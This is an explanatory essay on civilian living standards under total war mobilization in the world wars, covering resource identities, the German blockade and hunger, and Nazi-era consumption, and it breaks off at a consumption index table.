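# Civilian Living Standards under Total War Mobilization in the Twentieth Century

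## How an economy pays for a war, and what civilians give up

Total war mobilization is the shift of an economy's labour, materials and output to war on a scale that leaves civilians only what the war effort can spare. Governments attempted it twice in the twentieth century, in the First World War (1914–1918) and the Second (1937–1945 in Asia, 1939–1945 in Europe). The major economies mobilised 30 to 60% of national income in the first war and 50 to 70% in the second, according to the economic historians Stephen Broadberry and Mark Harrison, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Some Economics of World War II* (2020). Civilians gave up food, fuel, clothes and new houses to free resources for the war.

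Civilian hardship varied enormously between countries. Britain relied heavily on imported food and fuel but got through the Second World War without a major breakdown of food or power supplies (Harrison, *The economics of World War II*, 1998). In the Soviet Union, which put a roughly similar share of its output into the war, millions starved (Harrison, *The Soviet Union*, 1998, a companion chapter).

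Nearly all the evidence on this kind of squeeze on civilian consumption comes from 1914 to 1945. Broadberry and Harrison (2008), in *Economics of the World Wars*, think the period was probably unique. Before 1914 most people were too poor to pay tax at the rates total war required, and officials lacked the typewriters, telegraphs and literate public they needed to count and direct the population. After 1945 any rich or large country could acquire devastating force by spending a few billion dollars on nuclear weapons.

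### Where the resources come from

Governments paid for the world wars with taxes, loans and newly created money. The choice of finance affects whose purchasing power shrinks, but a war also requires physical goods. In *Political Economy of War* (1921), the Cambridge economist Arthur Cecil Pigou asked how much a country can make available for immediate use in fighting. He listed extra production, reduced personal consumption, reduced new investment, the depletion of existing capital and, for countries that can still trade, foreign supplies. National accountants subtract depletion from new investment to get a single figure, which reduces the list to four sources: more output, less consumption, net disinvestment and supplies from abroad.

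Extra output comes from unused capacity. Pigou lists people of private means who had never worked, the retired, children who start work early, longer hours, fewer strikes and the near disappearance of unemployment. In a simple model of demand, such as the one in *The Economics of War* (2026), each extra unit of military spending raises output by 1 / (1 − c(1 − t) − i), where c is the share of extra after-tax income that households spend, t is the tax rate and i is the share of extra output that firms invest. With c at 0.6, t at 0.25 and i at 0.1, one unit of arms adds 2.2 units of output, and civilians end up better off. The formula puts no limit on output, so it can only fit an economy with idle workers and machines, such as Germany's when it began rearming. According to Harrison's *Resource mobilization for World War II* (1988), the Soviet Union had no slack left by the late 1930s and had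 to take the resources from civilians, above all from household consumption. Harrison estimates that wartime growth supplied about two-thirds of the increase in domestically financed war spending in the United States, just over half in Britain and at most a third in Germany.

Some of that growth is overstated. Many of the women who entered British war industry after 1914 had been domestic servants or had run their own homes, and Pigou warned against treating all their factory work as an addition to the country's production. Part of it replaced work that had made home life more comfortable. The accounts include the loss of a paid servant's work but not the loss of unpaid cooking, washing and childcare, so no consumption series shows how much of this unpaid work civilians gave up.

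Net disinvestment means letting buildings, machines and stocks wear out or run down without replacing them, which frees resources now but leaves the country poorer later. Before the First World War, on the estimates that Pigou cites, Britain added £300 to £400 million a year to its capital at home and abroad and used another £170 million worth of effort on upkeep. A government that stopped both could in principle free £470 to £570 million a year without reducing civilian consumption. Some capital could also be sent to the front, as when English and Canadian railways tore up track and shipped it to France. But this source is limited, since a country that lets its wheat stock fall from ten weeks' supply to three has only three weeks' supply left to draw on.

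In the First World War, Britain paid for supplies from abroad by selling its citizens' dollar securities and borrowing. In the Second, it depended on Lend-Lease, under which the United States supplied its allies without charge, while Germany took supplies from the countries it had occupied. Net imports reached 17% of national income in Britain in 1940 and in Germany in 1942, by Harrison's 1988 estimates. For the Soviet Union, *Industry and the Economy* (Harrison 2009) puts foreign aid at about 5% of available resources in 1942 and 10% in 1943 and 1944. Harrison also reports that Germany extracted 30 to 40% of the wartime national product of France, the Netherlands and Norway, which left much less for civilians there.

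Reduced consumption has to cover whatever the other three sources do not.

### An identity and an invented example

A country's supplies are its own output plus whatever it gets from abroad. Civilians consume part, the military uses part, and the rest goes into civilian investment. Put consumption on the left and the relation reads:

C = Y + F − M − I

C is consumption, Y is output after an allowance for wear and tear on capital, F is net foreign supply, M is military use, and I is civilian investment, which is negative when a country does not replace all the capital that wears out. *The Economics of War* uses a similar identity for an economy without foreign trade, Y = C + I + G<sub>c</sub> + G<sub>m</sub>, which gives civilian government services a separate term instead of including them in C. An identity is true by definition and does not explain causes, but it shows that comparing war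 economies by military spending alone leaves out output, foreign supply and civilian investment.

Take an invented country with an output of 100 in peacetime, and send it to war in two different ways.

| | Peace | War economy that grows | War economy that shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output (Y) | 100 | 110 | 70 |
| Net foreign supply (F) | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Military use (M) | 10 | 55 | 38.5 |
| Civilian investment (I) | 15 | −5 | −5 |
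| Consumption (C) | 75 | 68 | 41.5 |
| Military use as a share of output | 10% | 50% | 55% |
| Change in consumption | | −9% | −45% |

In the growing economy, the military takes 45 more than in peacetime. Extra output covers 10 of that, foreign supply 8, and the swing in investment from +15 to −5 another 20, so civilian consumption falls by the remaining 7. In the shrinking economy, the military gains only 28.5, yet civilians lose 33.5. Output falls by 30, which together with the military's gain leaves 58.5 to be covered, and foreign supply and the swing in investment cover only 25. The slightly higher military share accounts for little of the civilian loss. If the shrinking economy had held its military use to exactly half of output, consumption would still have fallen by 40%, to 45. Knowing only that a country put half its output into war is therefore not enough to tell whether its civilians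 were inconvenienced or starving.

The figures also need adjusting for people in uniform, whose food, clothing and housing come out of the military budget, so that fewer civilians share what is left. Harrison made this point in 1988 against the assumption that Germany's high military spending must have meant equally heavy losses for German households. If a tenth of the invented population joins up, about the proportion Britain reached, consumption per remaining civilian in the growing economy is 75.6, no lower than in peace. In the shrinking economy it is 46, still down by nearly two-fifths.

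### Military burdens and output in the Second World War

The military burden is military spending as a percentage of national output or income. Most later writers start from Harrison's comparison of the six largest war economies.

| Military burden, % | Prices | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | current | 1 | 2 | 11 | 31 | 42 | 42 |
| United States | constant (1958) | 1 | 2 | 11 | 32 | 43 | 45 |
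| Britain | current | 15 | 44 | 53 | 52 | 55 | 53 |
| Soviet Union | constant (1937) | – | 17 | 28 | 61 | 61 | 53 |
| Germany | current | 23 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 70 | – |
| Germany | constant (1939) | 23 | 40 | 52 | 63 | 70 | – |
| Italy | current | 8 | 12 | 23 | 22 | 21 | – |
| Japan | current | 22 | 22 | 27 | 33 | 43 | 76 |

Current prices value military and civilian goods at each year's own prices, and so reflect how scarce each had become. Constant prices value them at the prices of one chosen year, so that only quantities change, and are better suited to questions about welfare. The choice makes little difference for the United States and Germany but a large one for the Soviet Union, where weapons became cheaper while food prices soared. Harrison therefore gives only constant-price figures for the Soviet Union. Nobody knows whether Japan's current-price figures are too high or too low.

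The percentages are also shares of slightly different totals. Harrison divides British spending by net national expenditure, which is smaller than the gross totals he uses elsewhere, so the British burden appears higher. Harrison's 1988 article uses the same net basis for Britain and the United States, and there military spending peaked at 57% of national product in Britain and 54% in the United States, a much narrower gap than in the table. On that basis, the German forces used resources equal to 76% of national product in 1943, with 60% supplied by Germany itself and the rest from abroad.

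Harrison also gives output in billions of 1990 international dollars, a unit that adjusts for price differences between countries.

| Output, $ billion | 1938 | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 800 | 869 | 943 | 1,094 | 1,235 | 1,399 | 1,499 | 1,474 |
| Britain | 284 | 287 | 316 | 344 | 353 | 361 | 346 | 331 |
| Soviet Union | 359 | 366 | 417 | 359 | 274 | 305 | 362 | 343 |
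| Germany | 351 | 384 | 387 | 412 | 417 | 426 | 437 | 310 |
| Italy | 141 | 151 | 147 | 144 | 145 | 137 | 117 | 92 |
| Japan | 169 | 184 | 192 | 196 | 197 | 194 | 189 | 144 |

American output nearly doubled between 1938 and 1944, and British output rose by 27% to its peak in 1943. Soviet output fell by a third in two years as the German army overran the west of the country.

Multiplying the two tables gives a rough idea of what remained for non-war uses, before any foreign supply. In Britain this remainder fell by about a third between 1939 and 1943. In the Soviet Union it fell by about two-thirds between 1940 and 1943, although the Soviet burden in 1943 was only six percentage points above Britain's. The Soviet fall per head was smaller, because tens of millions of people were by then under German occupation. In the United States the remainder in 1944 was within 5% of its 1939 level, and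 household consumption kept rising throughout the war.

The Soviet Union in 1942 is the closest real case to the shrinking economy in the example. According to Harrison's 2009 chapter, more than 60% of output went to the war, gross investment was zero, stocks fell sharply and nobody replaced worn-out equipment. Total consumption was half its 1940 level, and consumption per head on Soviet-held territory fell by around 40%. Harrison doubts that the country could have kept this up for more than a few further months.

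Failing to mobilise does not spare a country's civilians. Italy's war burden never passed 23%, less than a third of Japan's peak, yet its output in 1945 was nearly 40% below its 1939 level.

### Measures of how civilians lived

Real consumption per head is the value of the goods and services that households use, adjusted for price changes and divided by population. Because it combines all goods and services, the figure alone does not show whether a fall of a fifth means that nobody can buy a car or that everybody is short of bread. It also depends on accurate prices. Under repressed inflation, controls hold official prices down while shelves empty and black-market prices rise, so dividing all household spending by the official price index overstates what people actually got.

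Reviewing Harrison's book in *Costly cogs of war* (Times Higher Education, 1998), the economic historian Alan Milward thought the existing data allowed only vague comparisons of how far each country cut civilian consumption. He also wondered whether producing the minimum that keeps war workers motivated is a civilian activity at all. These problems are a good reason to distrust a difference of a few percentage points between two countries, but they hardly cast doubt on one as large as that between Britain and the Soviet Union.

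Food has three measures, all in calories per person per day. Availability is a country's harvest, stocks and imports, less exports, seed and fodder, divided by its population. The ration is the amount a person's ration card entitles them to, and intake is what the person eats. Intake falls below the ration when shops run out of rationed food, and rises above it when people eat in canteens, grow potatoes or buy on the black market. Because availability is an average, it does not show how food is distributed. A national figure of 2,500 calories could mean that soldiers get 3,500 and pensioners 1,200. Many wartime governments ran a ration hierarchy, which set different rations for different groups according to work, status, race or need. Under such a system, a person's category often mattered more than the national average.

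Housing space is floor area per person. It shrinks when bombs destroy houses, when building stops, and when evacuees or munitions workers crowd into a town. Some of the net disinvestment in the accounts is deterioration of housing, such as leaking roofs that go unrepaired for lack of materials.

Height and weight provide evidence of civilian living standards that does not depend on prices or the honesty of ration officials. Adults lose weight within weeks when food runs short. Children's height reflects years of diet, illness and physical work, so doctors who measured schoolchildren after a war could find signs of shortages from several years earlier.

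Excess mortality is the number of deaths above what peacetime death rates would have produced. If 12 in every thousand people die in a normal year, a city of one million would have 12,000 deaths, so 20,000 deaths would be an excess of 8,000. The calculation requires a reliable population count, which is often hard to get when people are fleeing or being conscripted. It also cannot, by itself, distinguish deaths caused by hunger from those caused by the cold and infection that usually accompany it.

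### Why a rich country has more to cut

Subsistence is the level of food, warmth and shelter below which people lose weight, fall ill and begin to die. A country with higher output per head has a larger surplus above that level, and Harrison argues that this surplus made it easier for rich countries than for poor ones to commit half or more of their output to war.

Output per head varied widely between countries on the eve of the Second World War. According to figures Harrison compiled, in 1990 dollars, it was 6,134 in the United States in 1938, 5,983 in Britain, 5,126 in Germany, 3,244 in Italy, 2,356 in Japan, 2,150 in the Soviet Union, 778 in China and 627 in Britain's colonies. As an illustration, if bare subsistence cost 500 dollars a head each year and a government took half of all output for war, Britain would have about 2,990 dollars a head left, or six times subsistence, and the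 Soviet Union 1,075, or about twice subsistence. China would have 389 and the colonies about 314, so people there would start to die well before the government reached its target.

Real margins were thinner than these averages because incomes are unequal, and the poorest fall below the line long before the average does. Better-off households can first give up theatre seats, railway tickets and servants, but a household that spends nearly everything on bread can cut little else. Poor countries also had to keep much of their labour on the land. Harrison points out that the Soviet Union held millions of workers back from the army and the arms factories because its farms produced so little per worker.

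The size of an economy was therefore a poor guide to what a government could take. In 1913 Britain's colonies, excluding the self-governing dominions, had nearly eight times Britain's population and about the same total output. Most of that output went on keeping the colonial population alive, and Broadberry and Harrison conclude that little of it was available for fighting Germany. In 2020 Therese Anders, Jonathan Markowitz and Christopher Fariss used the same idea to create a statistic called surplus domestic product. PoliSciData's *Bread Before Guns* describes it as separating what a population needs for subsistence from what a state could spend on arms.

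In the poorer countries that went to war in 1914, grain that counted as surplus often stayed in the villages instead of reaching the army and the towns, because peasants saw less and less reason to sell it.

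## The First World War: blockade, failed rationing and hunger, 1914 to 1919

During the First World War, townspeople in Russia, Austria-Hungary and Germany went hungry, while British households ate more bread and less meat and fat than before the war. Before 1914, many observers had expected Britain to run out of food early in a long war and Russia to manage easily. Britain imported 58% of its calories and four-fifths of its wheat and flour, according to *Food Supply and World War One* (St John, 2023), a summary of the historian Avner Offer's book on farming and the war. Germany imported only 20 to 25% of its calories (Roads to the Great War, 2019). Russia was the world's leading grain exporter, and most Russians lived on food they grew themselves.

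### How Germany ran short of food

Germany lost its imports gradually. The British and French navies closed the routes into the North Sea in August 1914 and within a week had driven German merchant ships off the oceans, as Kramer (2020) describes in *Naval Blockade (of Germany)*. At first, food was a legal cargo unless it was meant for the German armed forces. Then in February 1915 Germany began sinking merchant ships around Britain without warning, and the Allies responded by banning all trade with Germany. Even so, the Netherlands sold Germany 5 million marks' worth of food a day in the first half of 1916 and replaced it with imports from overseas. British pressure on the Dutch, and American entry into the war in 1917, closed most of these indirect routes. By 1918 German imports of all kinds had fallen to a fifth of their pre-war volume.

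Germany depended much more on imports for fats and animal feed than for bread grain, since it grew more rye than it needed. A commission of food experts calculated in December 1914 that imports supplied 20% of the country's calories but 42% of its fats. The experts thought Germany could hold out for many years if people changed their diet, and the nutritionist Max Rubner told parliament much the same. This was reasonable in principle, because people could have eaten the large part of the grain and potato crop that was going to animals, but the plan could only work if German farms kept up their harvests.

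German harvests fell during the war. Two-thirds of the men who worked in farming joined the army, which also took the horses. In Westphalia, the area under wheat and potatoes fell by nearly a third and the area under rye by 23%, and Kramer sees no reason to think that other regions did much better. Fertiliser was also scarce, because the nitrogen in it was needed for explosives and had come by sea from Chile. German chemists had just learned to make ammonia from the air, and by the end of 1915 industry was meeting 70% of farmers' demand for nitrogen. Kramer counts that as a success, while Davis (2014), in *Food and Nutrition (Germany)*, lists the army's claim on nitrogen among the causes of falling harvests. The two accounts are compatible, because a farm that gets 70% of its usual nitrogen still grows less.

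The government tried to protect poorer consumers by capping prices, starting with potatoes in late 1914. In January 1915 it introduced ration cards for bread and forbade farmers to feed grain to their animals. Two months later it confiscated potatoes that farmers had set aside as feed and ordered them to slaughter unusually large numbers of livestock. It set up a War Food Office in May 1916, and by the next winter rations and price caps covered almost every food, as well as coal.

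Price ceilings drove food out of the shops. Farmers did better by feeding their potatoes to pigs, or selling them privately to townspeople with cash, than by selling them at the official price. Meat that cost just over one mark in Berlin on the eve of war cost more than 25 marks on the black market by September 1918. Regional governments also hoarded food. Württemberg declared that food produced there had to stay there, and eastern provinces refused to send the cities what they owed. Soldiers at the front came first, farmers fed themselves, and the rich could pay black-market prices. According to Kramer, this left about two-thirds of civilians short of food from 1915 onwards.

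Davis doubts that anyone can say whether Germans would have eaten better without the controls. Most of the public wanted more control and blamed officials for failing to enforce the rules.

### The turnip winter

According to the Landschaftsverband Rheinland, the Rhineland's regional authority, rain in the autumn of 1916 rotted potatoes in the ground. Farmers in regions with a surplus kept back much of what remained or fed it to their animals. During the exceptionally cold winter that followed, people in the cities ate swedes, a coarse root that farmers normally grew for livestock, and Germans still call that season the turnip winter.

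The official ration provided less than 1,000 calories a day at its lowest, according to Deutsche Nationalbibliothek's *Food and raw material supply*. Cronier (2021) reports in *Food and Nutrition* that by 1917 the authorities aimed to supply only about half of what an adult needed. Shops often lacked even the food that ration cards entitled people to.

Nobody could measure how much people ate beyond the ration, because so much of it was traded illegally or came from gardens and rabbit hutches, but it was clearly a lot. A trade unionist in Wuppertal told officials that everyone lived off the black market because they would starve otherwise, and Davis cites evidence that some people in institutions, who had only the ration, did starve. Most people therefore ate much more than the ration, though often far less than they needed. In April 1917 a medical officer in Wiesbaden reported that it was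 not unusual for healthy adults to have lost sixty pounds since the start of the war, even if they had tried every means of finding food.

The 1917 grain and potato harvest was much better, and calories recovered somewhat. But the diet contained even less fat and protein, and the weekly fat ration for ordinary consumers fell from 100 grams in 1917 to 70 grams in 1918.

### How many Germans died, and why

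In December 1918, a month after the armistice, the Reich Health Office reported 762,796 excess civilian deaths and attributed them to the blockade. The Office called the blockade a breach of international law in the title of its study, and Germany was about to negotiate a peace treaty, so the Office had an obvious motive to find a high number. But the British official history also gave a figure above 750,000, as Cundy (2015) notes. Later estimates range from 478,500, by the historian Jay Winter, to 800,000. The higher figure rests on German sources from just after the war, and one of the historians who cite it thinks it may be too high.

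Influenza makes deaths from hunger difficult to count. Davis gives deaths among German civilian women as just under 468,000 in 1916, just over 523,000 in 1917 and more than 644,000 in 1918. The pandemic killed about 175,000 German civilians of both sexes in the last months of the war, so it probably caused much of the 1918 increase. It cannot explain the roughly 55,000 additional deaths in 1917, the year that began with the turnip winter. Hunger also contributed to the influenza deaths, since underfed people were less able to resist infection.

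A high death toll would not by itself show that the blockade was the cause. Kramer argues that the blockade did comparatively little. Germany had gone to war against many of its own suppliers, who would have stopped selling to it even without a blockade. Countries that were fighting Germany by 1917 had also bought more than half of its exports, and without that income it could not pay for imports. Kramer concludes that the blockade and other economic warfare explain at most half of the loss that came from outside Germany, and that failures inside the country probably reduced the food supply by more.

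This argument works better for some goods than for others. In 1913 the United States supplied about two-fifths of Germany's imported wheat, and it stayed neutral until April 1917, so for more than two years only the blockade kept American wheat out. The amount was small, around 6% of Germany's own wheat and rye harvest. Fats were a much bigger loss. Germany had imported 97% of its vegetable fats and oils, and nearly half of its imported oilseeds came from the British Empire. The Allies refused to sell them, which Kramer does not count as blockade. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "blockade" means. But even the broadest definition does not cover Germany's own decisions to send farm workers to the front and set the price of potatoes.

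The Allies kept up the blockade after the armistice and lifted it fully only in July 1919. Working-class families in the cities suffered famine conditions for months, according to Kramer, while the German army held 1.5 million tons of food and Allied troops entering the Rhineland found plenty in the countryside. The first American food reached Germany in March 1919. The Allies' responsibility for hunger in those months is harder to dispute than for the war years, since the fighting was over and they had food to send.

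### What the children's measurements show

The best evidence of how hungry Germans were comes from their schools. Cox (2013), in *War, Blockades, and Hunger*, analysed a forgotten compilation of heights and weights that school doctors and teachers had recorded between 1914 and 1924, with 1915 missing. It gives averages for 2,426 groups, based on 590,088 measurements of children and adolescents. The type of school roughly indicates social class, because working-class and well-off children rarely attended the same schools.

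After adjusting for age, sex, place and class, Cox finds that children in 1918 were 1.8 cm shorter than in 1914. Weight was lowest in 1919, at 0.57 kg below the 1914 level. The height loss is an average over the whole country, including farm villages and rich suburbs, and equals more than a third of the 5.1 cm gap between upper-class and working-class children. Working-class children suffered the greatest deprivation. From about the age of fourteen, boys did worse than girls, perhaps because families divided food equally although adolescent boys need about a third more.

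These figures contradict claims that the wartime hunger was mostly propaganda. They also suggest that few families were living on the ration alone, because children eating half of what they needed would have lost much more than half a kilogram. Cox blames the blockade for the damage, but these measurements cannot separate the effect of lost imports from that of farmers selling food illegally.

Working-class children recovered quickly, roughly regaining their pre-war weight by 1921 and exceeding their pre-war height by 1923. Cox gives much of the credit to foreign aid, above all to the American Quakers, who began feeding German children in February 1920. Doctors examined the children and sorted them into four classes, and the Quakers gave those in the worst two an extra meal of 670 to 750 calories, often a sweet soup of cocoa, rice and condensed milk. At the peak in 1922 they fed about a million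 children a day. The aid must have helped, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because working-class children had begun to improve in 1919, before the Quakers arrived. By then the blockade had ended and men were returning to the farms. The 1924 figures are a little suspicious, because average weight was 2.9 kg above the 1914 level, up from only 0.7 kg above it the year before. A change in which schools sent in measurements could produce a jump like that.

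Smaller studies followed groups of children once they were eating properly again. In *Emotional Deprivation in Children*, Rogol (2020) describes a Swiss charity that took in German children aged 8 to 14 for six to eight weeks. On average they gained 3.3 kg and grew 2.9 cm, about as much as children that age normally grow in half a year. Thirty girls in another Swiss community grew about 3 cm in six weeks. But 512 severely undernourished children at a Berlin hospital grew only 3 to 4 cm in six months. Many were orphans or came from very poor families, and when treatment began more than half were 5 to 15 cm below the average height for their age. Rogol suspects that they lacked affection as well as food. They were also in far worse condition at the start, so the comparison cannot show how much each lack mattered.

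### Russia and Austria-Hungary

Russia had been exporting grain, so it did not depend on grain imports that a blockade could cut off, yet by 1916 its cities were critically short of food. In *Why the Rich Won*, Harrison (2004) attributes the shortage to peasants having less reason to sell. They grew food mainly to eat and sold the rest to buy cloth, tools and other factory goods. The war took young men and horses from the villages, and Russia's small industrial sector switched to supplying the army, so there was soon little for peasants to buy. They fed themselves first, then their livestock, and buried some of what was left. One observer, quoted by Harrison, called this the peasant's "secession from the economic fabric of the nation".

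The Russian government then made things worse by fixing low purchase prices for grain to save money, which gave peasants even less reason to sell. The army had first claim on the grain that reached the market, since hungry soldiers will not fight, and workers in the towns got the rest at soaring prices. Russia had built its railways to carry grain abroad, and they coped badly when they had to supply cities at home and a huge moving front. Harrison thinks the country still had enough food for everyone. People in the towns went hungry because they could no longer get a share of it.

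Austria-Hungary had a similar peasantry and an additional political problem. Austria depended heavily on food from Hungary, which had its own government, and no joint authority could move grain from one half of the empire to the other. The two halves set up a Joint Food Committee in early 1917, but Cronier describes it as largely powerless. For much of the war, the Austrian and German economies each produced 20 to 25% less than before 1914.

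Harrison's account of towns starving amid plenty fits Germany less well because, as Kramer objects, German farms did produce less food. Lower output and the difficulty of getting food from farms to towns also reinforced each other, since a farmer with a smaller harvest has less to spare once his family has eaten.

### Britain

Germany tried to blockade Britain as the Allies were blockading Germany. In December 1916 the head of the German naval staff, Henning von Holtzendorff, predicted that if submarines sank 600,000 tons of shipping a month, Britain would have to ask for peace after five months. Submarines sank an average of about 630,000 tons a month from February to May 1917, and the head of the Royal Navy warned the war cabinet of certain disaster.

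Britain avoided disaster and, unlike Germany, kept the imports it had always relied on. Once merchant ships sailed in convoys with warship escorts, 99% arrived safely. From July 1917 to July 1918 the Allies' shared shipping pool carried 10 million tons of food, and Britain could buy from North America on credit. At home, the government offered farmers higher prices, and they ploughed up more land in response. Harrison points out that this was easier because British farming had shrunk so much before the war, leaving plenty of idle land and high output per worker. Nationwide rationing began only in February 1918, more than three years after Germany introduced bread cards, when Britain still had food to share out.

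### Did the poorest economies break first?

Harrison finds that in both world wars, countries that were richer beforehand generally kept up production better. He compares nine countries between 1913 and 1917, and adds eleven from the second war. Across all twenty, a country with twice another's income per head had a change in output about 23 percentage points more favourable. Income alone explains much of the variation, and income and the war in question together explain three-fifths of it.

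Distance from the fighting seriously complicates this result, as Harrison himself reports. The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were rich, but they were also an ocean away from the war. When he allows for distance, the estimated output advantage of doubling income falls to about 6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero with so few countries. The link between wealth and output may therefore largely reflect distance from the front. The link between wealth and the ability to raise an army is fairly secure, because richer countries still put a larger share of their men into uniform after the same adjustment.

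The poorest countries fit the theory. Russia, the poorest of the nine, collapsed first, and Austria-Hungary was the next poorest. The Ottoman Empire, which Harrison's comparison omits for lack of annual figures, lost 30 to 40% of its output by 1918. Famine in Mount Lebanon, then an Ottoman province, killed between 120,000 and 200,000 people, about a third of the population. Locusts, military requisitions, the Allied sea blockade and a land blockade imposed by the Ottoman governor all contributed to the famine.

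The pattern is much less clear in the middle of the scale. By Harrison's figures, France was slightly poorer than Germany, and it had lost a fifth of its cereal production to the fighting. Its output fell sharply in 1917, but it had no turnip winter. Italy was poorer than France and had a large peasantry, yet its economy did not collapse either. Harrison leaves Italy out of the comparison because the accepted estimates show its output rising by a third, which he finds hard to believe. He counts Germany among the economies that failed because they were poor, on the grounds that so many of its people worked on unproductive farms. That is a fair description of German agriculture, but it stretches the definition of a poor country.

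Unlike Germany, France and Italy could draw on Allied ships, American loans and overseas grain. Harrison sets aside trade and lending between allies for simplicity, but they seem to explain much of what income does not. Peasants in most of these countries had similar reasons to hold back grain, but governments that could import food depended less on this grain. Without imports, a government had to get grain from its own villages, which required either goods to offer in exchange or officials capable of collecting it, and Russia and Austria-Hungary were short of both.

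### The lesson governments drew

In Russia, hunger in the cities helped bring down the tsar in 1917. Its role in Germany's defeat is less clear. Writing for CEPR, a network of economists, Harrison calls hunger decisive in the collapse of the German home front in 1918, but rejects the idea that the Allied food weapon starved Germany out of the war. Kramer goes further, arguing that civilian morale played no part in the high command's decision to stop fighting. The army was losing in the field and running out of fuel, and civilians were eating better than they had in the turnip winter. The generals Hindenburg and Ludendorff later blamed the home front anyway, which deflected blame from themselves.

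*Economic Warfare* (Harrison 2023) surveys both world wars and concludes that economic warfare acts slowly and works alongside fighting instead of replacing it. The next generation of politicians took the simpler view that a hungry home front can lose a war. The Nazi leadership resolved that Germany would never again depend on imported food that an enemy navy could block. Stalin had seen Russian peasants withhold their grain, so he forced them onto collective farms where the state could take it first.

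## Germany, 1933 to 1945: how much civilians gave up

Germany was diverting resources from civilians to the military well before the Second World War began. By 1938–39 the armed forces took 19% of national income, compared with 3% in 1914, according to Richard Overy's chapter on Germany in Broadberry and Harrison's *The Economics of the Second World War* (2020). Two-thirds of industrial investment in 1939 went into war-related projects, and in May of that year 28% of manufacturing workers were filling military orders.

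### Living standards before the war

Rearmament need not have hurt consumers at first, because so many Germans were out of work. Harrison (1988) noted that the increase in national product between 1932 and 1938 was almost three times the increase in military spending. Spoerer and Streb (2013) quote an older account in which arms and consumer goods both increased until 1936, and civilian consumption had matched or passed its previous peak by 1937.

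In an earlier paper, *Guns and Butter* (2010), Spoerer and Streb compared German diets in 1927–28 and 1935–36 using revealed preference, which assumes that a household prefers the basket of food it buys to any other it could have afforded. By this test, the diet of 1935–36 was worse, although output per head was much higher by then, and consumers were probably still worse off in 1937–38. The Nazi government controlled food prices, so families often had to buy something other than what they wanted. *Feast or famine*, a study of 4,376 household budgets from 1927 and 1937, estimates that this forced switching cost an average working-class household the equivalent of 7% of its disposable income. Ordinary consumption totals miss this loss because they count money spent on unwanted substitutes the same as money spent on preferred foods.

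Clothing was also scarce. Buchheim (2010), in *Der Mythos vom „Wohlleben“* ("the myth of the good life"), describes serious gaps in the supply of textiles to private customers before 1939. Any comparison that starts in 1938 therefore uses a level of consumption that rearmament had already held down.

The memory of hunger and strikes in 1918 gave the government a political reason to be careful with food. It supported farmers and controlled food markets but could not make Germany self-sufficient, so it planned to take food from conquered land in the east (Harrison and Voth 2025, *War of attrition*). Historians disagree about what the memory of 1918 meant for consumers at home. Tim Mason argued in the 1960s that Hitler feared the workers too much to cut their living standards. Overy thinks the regime was more secure than that. He argues that it wanted to guarantee everyone a bare minimum and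 avoid another turnip winter, but was quite willing to cut anything above that minimum.

### The argument over a comfortable war economy

The belief that German civilians sacrificed little during the war began with American bombing analysts. In 1945 economists at the United States Strategic Bombing Survey tried to explain why such a large industrial country had made so few weapons early in the war. Nicholas Kaldor, who worked on the survey, concluded that Germany had not seriously tried to use its full war potential or demanded ruthless sacrifices of its people. His colleague Burton Klein wrote in 1959 of a "prosperous civilian economy". In 1965 the historian Alan Milward explained these findings by arguing that Hitler had planned a series of short wars that needed only a limited stock of arms. Milward argued that the burden on civilians therefore stayed very light until the German advance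 stalled in Russia and full mobilization began in early 1942.

Kaldor and Klein's best evidence was the output of arms. In figures that Harrison reproduces, German munitions production was worth 6 billion dollars in both 1940 and 1941, while Britain's rose from 3.5 to 6.5 billion. German output then nearly tripled by 1944. An economy that could nearly triple its arms production under heavy bombing must have had spare resources, and Kaldor and Klein assumed that these had been keeping civilians comfortable.

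Klein's own national accounts do not fit this view well. Harrison and Voth reprint them in billions of marks at 1939 prices. The identity C = Y + F − M − I can be used to trace where the resources for war came from.

| Germany, billion marks at 1939 prices | 1939 | 1943 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government spending, mostly military | 45 | 109 | +64 |
| Output | 129 | 150 | +21 |
| Net imports | 1 | 21 | +20 |
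| Investment | 14 | 5 | −9 |
| Consumer spending | 71 | 57 | −14 |

Households gave up 14 billion of the 64 billion, a little over a fifth, and foreign countries contributed more. But the 14 billion was a fifth of what German consumers had been buying. Households had given up all of it by 1942 and more than half by 1941, when, according to Milward, the burden was still very slight.

These accounts are rough. Later research found much more industrial investment than Klein knew about, so Germany was running down its capital less than the table suggests. Klein also left out many of the goods the army took abroad, and he may have put household consumption about 5% too high. None of these corrections raises the estimate of German consumers' living standards.

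Overy argues, mainly from spending, that the German government was not holding back on mobilization. The military budget rose from 17 billion marks in 1938–39 to 38 billion the next year and 56 billion the year after. Consumption per head fell by a quarter between 1938 and 1942, about twice the British fall. Germany also lacked the large reserve of housewives available for work that supporters of the older view had assumed, since women already made up 37% of the workforce in 1939, a larger share than Britain or the United States reached at any point in the war.

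Overy blames waste, rather than high household consumption, for Germany's low weapons output. The armed forces insisted on high technical quality, kept asking factories for small changes and distrusted mass production, and nobody coordinated their demands. Aircraft production took 40% of the resources set aside for the war economy, yet output stagnated in 1940 and 1941. The historians Adam Tooze and Lutz Budrass dispute this explanation. Tooze points to shortages of raw materials, and both find that productivity rose steadily from 1939 as managers and workers learned their jobs, with no sudden end to inefficiency in 1942. Overy replies that Germany had more steel, coal and aluminium than Britain and still made fewer weapons of almost every major type.

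Germany's heavy spending on soldiers may partly explain how it could take a great deal from consumers and still have few tanks to show for it. Harrison estimates that in 1941 Germany spent 80 pfennigs on munitions for every mark of military pay, whereas Britain spent £3.40 for every pound of pay. Britain was building ships and bombers, which accounts for some of the gap. The debate over waste in the factories and the army is unsettled, but all sides accept that civilians had been giving things up since 1939.

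### Reading the consumption index

One index of personal consumption seems to support the older view. *Livelihood of Populace in Wartime*, a lecture by Takeda (2004), compares Germany and Japan, with 1937 as 100. The German figures are higher in the war years, with Japan down to 61 by 1944.

| | 1937 | 1938 | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German personal consumption, 1937 = 100 | 100 | 106 | 114 | 106 | 103 | 93 | 91 | 83 |
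| Klein's consumer spending, billion marks | – | 70 | 71 | 66 | 62 | 57 | 57 | 53 |

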